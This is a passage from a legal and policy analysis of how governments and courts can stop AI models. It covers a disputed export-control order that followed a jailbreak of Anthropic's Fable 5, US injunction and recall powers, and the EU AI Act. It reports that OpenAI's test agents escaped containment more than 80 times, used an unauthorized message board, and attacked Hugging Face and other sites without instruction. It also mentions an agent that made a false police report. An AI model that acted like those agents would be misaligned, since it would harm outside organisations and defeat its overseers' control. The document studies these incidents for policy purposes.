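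If those tests are right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from what Amazon demonstrated. But the tests come from Anthropic, which had the most to lose, and they compare models only on the tasks in Amazon's report. The same prompts might have worked on harder tasks that weaker models cannot do. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any such ability, and the government has published no evidence that it did. Anthropic also says that researchers from Commerce's own testing unit examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", an assessment that is hard to reconcile with a grave vulnerability.

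Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote that the two sides' accounts could not both be true and that the public could not tell which was right (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). But parts of both could be true. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw Fable 5 because it thought the finding was trivial. The main disagreement is about how severe a jailbreak must be before a model should come off the market, and neither the industry nor the government had an agreed scale for judging severity.

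Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The jailbreak in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is correct. Such a scale could supply the trigger that the June order lacked, although officials would probably want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

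Withdrawing the models also had drawbacks for security. More than 80 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless because it took tools away from defenders while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. Krikorian cited his own company's Firefox team, which had used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find 271 bugs that it fixed in a single release. He also cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Those results support his point about the earlier model but do not measure Mythos 5.

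According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, foreign governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and the order cut off close allies along with everyone else. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a country dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight".

### Whether the order was lawful

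Rozenshtein's article appeared on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought the order's legal framework was at least superficially plausible, and contrasted it with the Pentagon's "legally dubious" supply-chain designation. But he wrote that it mattered whether the government was controlling the model's weights, particular dangerous outputs or all access to the running model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written with the letter's text available, is more skeptical. The letter restricted the models as a whole, which is harder to justify than a control on weights or specified outputs.

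Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach, or serve, the military intelligence services of certain countries. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers a few others, such as Iran and North Korea. Lutnick's order applied to all foreigners, including those from countries the section does not cover, such as Canada.

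Commerce could answer that a Russian officer could use an account that isn't in his own name, so only a worldwide restriction would keep him out. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities give the claimed risk some factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using this rule to require licenses for all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

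The rule also defines a "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining items on certain military control lists, or incorporating something into them, in support of a military intelligence service. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick's letter identified no such use that the models would make possible.

Lutnick's other authority was section 4817 of the U.S. Code, the part of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows "interim controls" and gives the example of informing a person that a license is required, so Congress clearly authorized this kind of letter. But the interim controls apply to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period.

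On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that Commerce's June letter had no interagency review and needed none. He may be right about letters under section 744.22. But section 4817 lets Commerce act quickly on a technology after the government has identified it, and Commerce has not shown that it identified these models in that way.

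Section 4817 also bars Commerce from using it to control anything that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts, including "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay treats that exemption as a limit on sanctions but not on export controls, although section 4817 includes it. If a court considered Fable 5 or its answers informational materials, Commerce could therefore rely only on the military-intelligence rule.

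The most important legal question for future orders is whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Ordinary users receive only the model's answers. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives technology in the legal sense, which makes this the easiest case. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for some of the company's foreign employees.

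Under the regulations, technology is released when a foreigner's inspection of an item reveals it, or through an oral or written exchange. The Harvard Law Review essay cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology is not a release, since it reveals nothing. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent the letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, and the bill suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

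One of Commerce's two possible replies depends on distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this, so Commerce could argue that access to a model gradually gives away the technology inside it. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a deemed export.

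Rozenshtein suggested the other reply, that some of the model's answers might themselves be technology. Instructions for building a hacking tool could count as information necessary to develop a controlled item, and the user plainly receives them. This argument seems stronger than the one about distillation, but it supports a much narrower order. Commerce would have to specify which answers it meant and which controlled items they helped to develop, and Lutnick specified neither in his letter. To ban all access, Commerce would also have to find that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, and that finding would depend on the disputed jailbreak.

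The regulations also do not cover published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this exception a plausible defense for Anthropic, because Fable 5 was widely available. But Anthropic had published a service and kept the software on its servers, so the exception fits open-weight models far better. If Anthropic argued that public access amounted to publishing the model, it would be treating access as a way of distributing software, which would weaken its argument that access releases nothing. If Commerce argues that every user receives the model, however, a model open to hundreds of millions of people starts to look published.

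Judging by the published arguments, Commerce probably had authority over the models' weights and might have had it over some outputs. Its authority to stop ordinary foreign users from querying the models looks weak, particularly for users living in the United States.

A court might have settled the question in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion then dropped its claims, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

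Anthropic never sued over the order, so no judge ruled on it. The company chose to negotiate while it was still fighting the Pentagon in separate cases in two courts. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies might also get faster results by cooperating. That is sensible advice for a company losing customers every day, but if every developer follows it, the government can keep using a power of doubtful legality without having to defend it in court.

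### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, mainly so that officials could assess its hacking abilities, and could work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order gave Lutnick no legal basis for his letter, and Section 3(c), which Perez quotes, states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

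Before Anthropic released Fable 5, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped it test the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to the company's statement of 12 June. The US government still issued its order three days after the release.

OpenAI released the next frontier model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic. It limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government, and said it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

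No order compelled OpenAI to wait. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and that Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined in some form by May 2026. Anthropic had also just lost two models in one evening, which very likely affected OpenAI's decision, although OpenAI has not said so.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these events together amount to licensing. It says the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, without explicit authority from Congress. It also fears that a president could use this control to reward allies, such as by treating one political party as a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other.

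Kessler's testimony supports part of this argument, because a process is hardly voluntary if an official reminds companies of the penalty for staying out of it. When asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he replied that developers now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread if its developer ignored the process in the executive order.

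The comparison with licensing is less exact in other ways. Commerce has publicly used export controls against one developer's models, and Mayer Brown thinks BIS may have been concerned with those models' offensive capabilities rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. A company applying for a license also normally knows the criteria, receives a decision and can challenge a refusal. Without such rules, the system is harder for developers than licensing would be, because they may need permission but cannot find out in advance how to get it. Both Anthropic and the Center for American Progress accept that the government may sometimes need to block or restrict a dangerous model, but they object to its doing so without a statute and a known procedure.

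The framework has not publicly provided that procedure. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask what it contained. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

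On 29 September, companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An outside auditor might notice a danger that a company's own staff had missed or played down, but a voluntary accord gives no official the legal power to stop a model. To do that, the administration would still have to rely on older laws such as the one behind Lutnick's letter.

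## Courts, consumer-protection law and recall powers

American judges already have something close to the power to stop an AI model. A court can order a company to stop breaking the law, sometimes on the day someone asks, and can punish those who disobey. But a judge cannot act until someone with the right to sue brings a case, identifies who is responsible and shows which law they are breaking.

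### Restraining orders and injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Because a full trial can take years, courts also grant two temporary kinds. A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are until the judge can hear both sides. A federal judge can issue one without notifying the defendant if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable harm would happen before the defendant could be heard. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for the same length of time. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the defendant and usually lasts until the court decides the case.

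The Supreme Court set out the federal test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Applicants must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors them, and that the order serves the public interest. In that case, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off California because it could injure whales. The Court ruled for the Navy and held that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. That requirement is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to stop an AI system because of a small chance of catastrophe.

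State courts have their own rules, and California's favor public officials more. If a statute expressly allows an official to seek an injunction, and the official will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the injunction would cause it grave harm.

Courts can act within weeks. Anthropic sued the Pentagon on 9 March 2026, and the California court suspended the supply-chain designation 17 days later. Restraining orders can come much faster, and courts have used them against running software. In April 2011, the Justice Department sued the unknown operators of Coreflood, a program that had infected more than two million computers and stole passwords from them. A federal judge in Connecticut issued a restraining order that let the government replace the servers controlling the program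 and send infected computers a command to stop it. The program restarted whenever a computer rebooted, so the new servers had to keep repeating the command.

The government could write an order against Coreflood without knowing who ran it, because it knew which servers and internet addresses controlled it. In the Hugging Face attack, nobody knew before 20 July that the agents were running on OpenAI's machines, so until then a court would have had no one to send an order to, however quickly it could act.

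### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal consumer-protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

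Under section 13(b), the FTC can ask a federal court for a restraining order or preliminary injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law or is about to. The court must weigh the equities and the agency's chance of success, but the FTC doesn't have to show irreparable harm separately, so this test is easier to meet than the ordinary one. The violation must be current or imminent, however. In 2019, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected an FTC case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma because the conduct had ended about five years before the agency sued. OpenAI could make a similar argument about July's attack because it had shut down the models involved by the end of that month, though later incidents would weaken that argument.

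The FTC has also made companies delete AI models. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever, which used face recognition to group pictures of the same person. In January 2021, the FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but that it was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off. It also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them, and had used some customers' photos to build face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. In the settlement, which became final that May, the company agreed to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them.

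The Everalbum settlement shows that an American agency can get a trained model deleted under a 1914 statute, but it is a poor guide to emergencies. It came four years after the company introduced the feature in 2017. Everalbum also agreed to the order, so no court ruled on whether the FTC could have forced the deletion. The remedy was based on how Everalbum got its data, so deleting a model that was trained on lawful data but turned out to be good at hacking would need a different justification.

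If attackers used an American model against American hospitals, the FTC could argue that continuing to serve known attackers is an unfair practice. It has brought comparable cases against companies whose weak security let hackers steal customers' data. It lost one of them in 2018, when the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that its order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to maintain a reasonable security program was too vague to enforce. The FTC could avoid that defect by ordering a developer to close certain accounts or turn off a named tool, rather than to "contain your agents properly."

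The FTC's view of AI has also changed. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews, on the theory that supplying such a tool was itself unlawful. In December 2025, the commissioners set aside the settlement order because they considered it an undue burden on AI innovation. They are therefore unlikely to try an aggressive legal theory against a frontier developer.

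### Why computer-crime law reaches users first

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. The attackers in the hospital case plainly do this, and it makes no difference that they use an AI agent rather than an ordinary program. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, as Perez notes, directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization".

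The developer is in a different position because it supplies a general tool with many lawful uses and usually does not know what a particular customer is doing. To convict it of helping, prosecutors would have to prove that it meant the crime to succeed. Their case would be stronger if the developer kept serving an account after receiving proof that the account was being used to attack hospitals, but being indifferent to the attacks is still not quite the same as intending them to succeed.

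The Hugging Face attack is even harder to prosecute. OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack targets inside a closed test, but the agents planned the attack on Hugging Face without being told to, and prosecutors cannot charge an agent. The Act's offense of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who first intentionally accessed the computer without authorization.

Victims can also sue under the same Act for compensation and an injunction, but Congress barred such suits over the negligent design or manufacture of software. OpenAI could argue that a badly isolated test is a case of negligent design. Hugging Face could reply that its complaint concerns what OpenAI's agents did from OpenAI's own computers, not a product it had bought. I don't expect a judge to settle that in an afternoon, as a restraining order would require.

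### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under state laws that long predate AI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, the company OpenAI Group PBC and 100 defendants whom the state may identify later.

Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that it let its agents enter other organizations' systems without authorization. The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as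 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the danger badly contained tests pose to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the tests' value to society.

The allegations go beyond Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) describes claims that in May and June OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of program code, and made roughly 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Rijo's *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. Bonta's press release calls the more than 80 losses of control "cyber incidents", but Rijo points out that the complaint describes only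 some of them that way, so the figure is not a count of attacks on outsiders.

Bonta wants the court to end the alleged nuisance, change how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, and make it give up any profits from the practices. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 for 80 losses of control, or $44 million for the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded. Both sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the injunction matters more.

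OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No ruling on the allegations had become public by early December.

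Deception is the most conventional of Bonta's theories. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, the state could win without a new legal theory. But a company can avoid further deception claims by promising less. To challenge the testing itself, Bonta needs the unfairness or nuisance theory, and courts disagree about how broadly nuisance applies. California's courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, in a case that began in 2000 and settled in 2019. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to a maker of opioid drugs. Bonta's claim has one advantage over those in both cases, because it concerns what OpenAI did with its own computers rather than what customers did with a product after buying it.

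The suit was slow for an emergency measure. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued four months after the attack and does not appear to have asked for a temporary restraining order. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

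Private groups can use the same law. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop the development of advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). Since 2004, however, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on incidents such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police, and on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. The warnings are evidence of what executives believe, but a judge would still have to decide whether the harm is likely enough to justify stopping the five companies' work.

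### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that Bonta, announcing his suit, compared AI with cars and toys, whose makers must not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". Cars, toys and aircraft also have federal safety agencies, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has one of the strongest powers among them to stop unsafe activity. Its administrator can issue an order at once, with or without notice, if they believe that an emergency affecting air safety requires immediate action.

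A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused a new flight-control program to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines how pilots should respond, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix.

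On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That evening, the FAA's acting administrator said the agency's review gave no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after investigators found new evidence in the wreckage and satellite data showed that the plane had followed a similar path to the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018. The FAA's emergency order barred American airlines from flying the two MAX models then in service, and anyone from flying them in American airspace, but allowed planes already in the air to finish their journeys.

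The FAA had not established why the Ethiopian plane crashed. Its order cited only the possibility of a shared cause, which is less than a court would normally want before granting an injunction. The grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved new pilot training. During that time, the burden was on Boeing to show that the plane was safe.

The FAA had this power but did not use it early. It had an alarming forecast in December but grounded the plane only in March, after a second crash and after most other major regulators had acted. OpenAI's staff made a similar choice on a smaller scale in June 2026, when they saw agents using an unauthorized message board and let the test continue.

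### Different triggers for trains, cars, products and drugs

Other American safety agencies have weaker or narrower powers than the FAA, and Congress gave each a different trigger.

| Who decides | What they must find | What they can do first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Railroad Administration | An unsafe condition or practice that creates an emergency, with a hazard of death, injury or significant environmental harm | Restrict or ban the practice by their own order |
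| Secretary of Health and Human Services | An imminent hazard to public health from an approved drug | Suspend the drug's approval, then offer the maker a prompt hearing |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | An imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury | Ask a federal court to seize the product or restrict it |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | A safety defect in a vehicle, or a breach of a safety standard | Order a recall after hearing from the manufacturer |

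The Federal Railroad Administration can issue an emergency order before an accident happens in the United States. In July 2013, an unattended oil train rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. Less than a month later, the agency restricted when American railroads could leave trains carrying dangerous materials unattended. An AI agency with similar power could respond to an incident at one developer by restricting the same practice at all of them. Neither California Attorney General Rob Bonta nor the FTC can do that by suing one company.

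The power to suspend drugs has hardly been used, though it appears strong. The health secretary suspended the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977, but allowed about 90 days for patients to change treatment. Doctors needed that time, and hospitals or power companies that depend on an AI model might also need time if it were suspended.

Agencies that cannot immediately force a company to act can still warn the public. In April 2021, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told families with small children to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after dozens of incidents and one child's death. Peloton called the warning misleading but agreed to a recall 18 days later.

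### Licenses, inspectors and incident data

The FAA could ground the MAX quickly because much of what it needed was in place before the emergency. Boeing needed the agency's approval to sell the design, and airlines needed certificates to fly it. FAA inspectors could examine the planes, airlines had to report serious defects, and the planes carried flight recorders. Even so, the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and had not fully understood the software that caused the crashes.

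No American agency has this combination of powers over frontier AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models that developers choose to share, but developers hold no license that it could suspend, and it has no inspectors with a right to enter a laboratory. After the July attack, a coalition of state attorneys general had to ask OpenAI for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as released, but it was an unreleased model under test, as inspectors would have known.

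California has used its licensing power to stop a company from operating one kind of AI, the driverless car. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, effective immediately, after concluding that the cars were not safe for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service across the country.

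The department did not have to win a lawsuit first because Cruise needed its permission to operate, whereas OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to launch tens of thousands of agents trained to hack. In the same week as Bonta's suit, CalMatters reported that a panel appointed by California's governor had since proposed giving the state an emergency shutdown power.

### Which harms these tools can stop

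Courts deal best with harm that is ongoing, visible and caused by one company. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October over ChatGPT's design and safety claims. The attorneys general allege that the chatbot has harmed children and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. If the allegations are right, the harm recurs, victims can testify to it, and OpenAI can change the product for everyone.

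A court is also better suited to the hospital case than most federal emergency statutes are. The attack is under way, the victims know which model is involved, and the developer has refused to act. A state attorney general could ask the same day for a restraining order limited to the accounts or model abilities the attackers are using. The legal theory would be new, but a judge could see what harm the order was meant to prevent.

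An attack that ends in hours leaves little time even for that. Leaked weights are harder to deal with, because an injunction generally binds only the parties, their agents and people working with them who know about it, not a stranger who has downloaded a copy. When harm is spread thinly across many people and companies, each victim may have lost too little to sue, and each defendant may have caused too little of the harm to be worth suing.

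Perez offers some evidence on how often law is the missing element. He had two language models code about 1,200 incidents of AI harm. By their coding, nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. The coding involves a good deal of guesswork about what might have happened, but the results fit the cases here. An injunction would help if a company could stop its product but refused to, and would do nothing if the company had lost the means to stop it.

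Harm that has not yet happened is the hardest for a court to address. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes making developers pay for the damage their models cause under the rules for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, which generally apply however careful the company was. This would give developers a reason to be careful beforehand and spare victims from having to prove negligence, but it would not let anyone stop a dangerous test before it hurt somebody. The FAA could ground a type of plane because two crashes might have had the same cause, whereas a plaintiff who wants to stop an AI model before its first disaster has to persuade a judge that the disaster is likely.

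## Powers to stop AI systems under the EU AI Act and Asian laws

The European Union regulates AI much as it regulates lifts and medical devices. Its AI Act of 2024 sets requirements that companies must meet before they sell a system, and lets officials take a dangerous system off the market without suing. But officials must follow a procedure, and as of December 2026 most of the requirements they would enforce do not yet apply. Laws in South Korea, China and Vietnam also let officials order AI systems to be stopped.

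The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a model or system and offers it under its own name. A provider may be the model's developer or a firm that builds a product on another company's model.

### Stop buttons, suspensions and recalls

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, lending or policing, and others because they are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot or coding agent is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. If the attack on American hospitals had happened in Europe, the Act would probably not have required the attackers' model to have a stop button.

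Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to let the person overseeing it "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. For a system that sorts emergency calls, a safe state presumably means that a human dispatcher takes over, because people could die if the system just stopped. The person with the button works for the deployer, and Perez points out that no public authority may press it or order anyone else to press it.

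A deployer must also monitor how the system behaves. Under Article 26, if a bank has reason to think that its loan-scoring system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system temporarily. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. The bank needs no permission, so this could be the fastest way to stop a system under the Act, but other banks can keep using it. Perez objects that the provider writes the instructions and that the bank cannot find the risks independently.

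Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching more customers, while a recall covers those who already have it. The Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system, so it can cover software that runs on a remote server and cannot be sent back. If a system meets every requirement but still turns out to be dangerous, Article 20 requires the provider to investigate and inform the authorities, but not to withdraw it.

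These duties can also move from one company to another. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider, and the original provider must then give it information and reasonable technical access. The duty to stop the system can therefore fall on a company that is less able to stop it.

If the companies do not act, responsibility passes to the market surveillance authority, the body in each EU country that polices products on sale. The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out the procedure. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, but has no deadline for doing so. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period it sets, of up to 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority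 must ban or restrict the system in its own country, withdraw it or recall it.

The authority then notifies the European Commission (the EU's executive body) and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the company has broken one of the Act's prohibitions. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take appropriate measures. Under Article 81, the Commission settles any objection within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.

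Article 80 also lets an authority challenge a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk. Article 82 lets an authority order a company to remove the danger from a high-risk system by a deadline the authority sets, even if the system complies with the Act. This is the Act's closest equivalent to the power that American regulators used to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, because it requires a finding of danger but not of a violation.

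An authority can act faster than these periods suggest. After a provider reports a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. EU market surveillance rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority makes an order. In an urgent case, the authority may act first, hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. This exception is an emergency power in the ordinary sense, but the authority still needs grounds under the AI Act for the order.

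### The separate route for general-purpose models

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations has systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system.

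The AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before such a request, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding.

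ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with such a request among the grounds for a fine, so the word "request" is misleading. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, but a company that openly refused a request would find it hard to deny having done so.

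Article 93 sets no deadlines. It requires an evaluation before the Commission requests measures to reduce a systemic risk, but a request for a withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore argue that it may request a withdrawal on strong outside evidence without completing its own evaluation. A court would probably still expect it to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

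Providers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, without waiting for the European Commission to ask. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. But each signatory decides for itself whether its risks are acceptable, and Anthropic and the US government disagreed about that question in June 2026.

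### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July, six days before those rules were due to apply.

| Provision | Who must act | Time limit | Position on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
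| Article 14: stop function | Provider | Before sale | Postponed |
| Article 20: correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Provider | Immediately | Postponed |
| Article 26: suspend use | Deployer | No fixed number of days | Postponed |
| Article 79: order to correct, then a ban or recall | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Up to 15 working days for the company to correct | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
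| Article 82: order about a compliant but dangerous system | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Set by the authority | Applies formally, but only to high-risk systems |
| Article 93: request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Commission | None | Applies since 2 August 2026 |

The first three provisions will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. But a system already on the market by then will generally be exempt until its provider changes the design significantly. Public authorities' systems will lose that exemption on 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also took AI in machinery, such as industrial robots, out of most of the Act, and required the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

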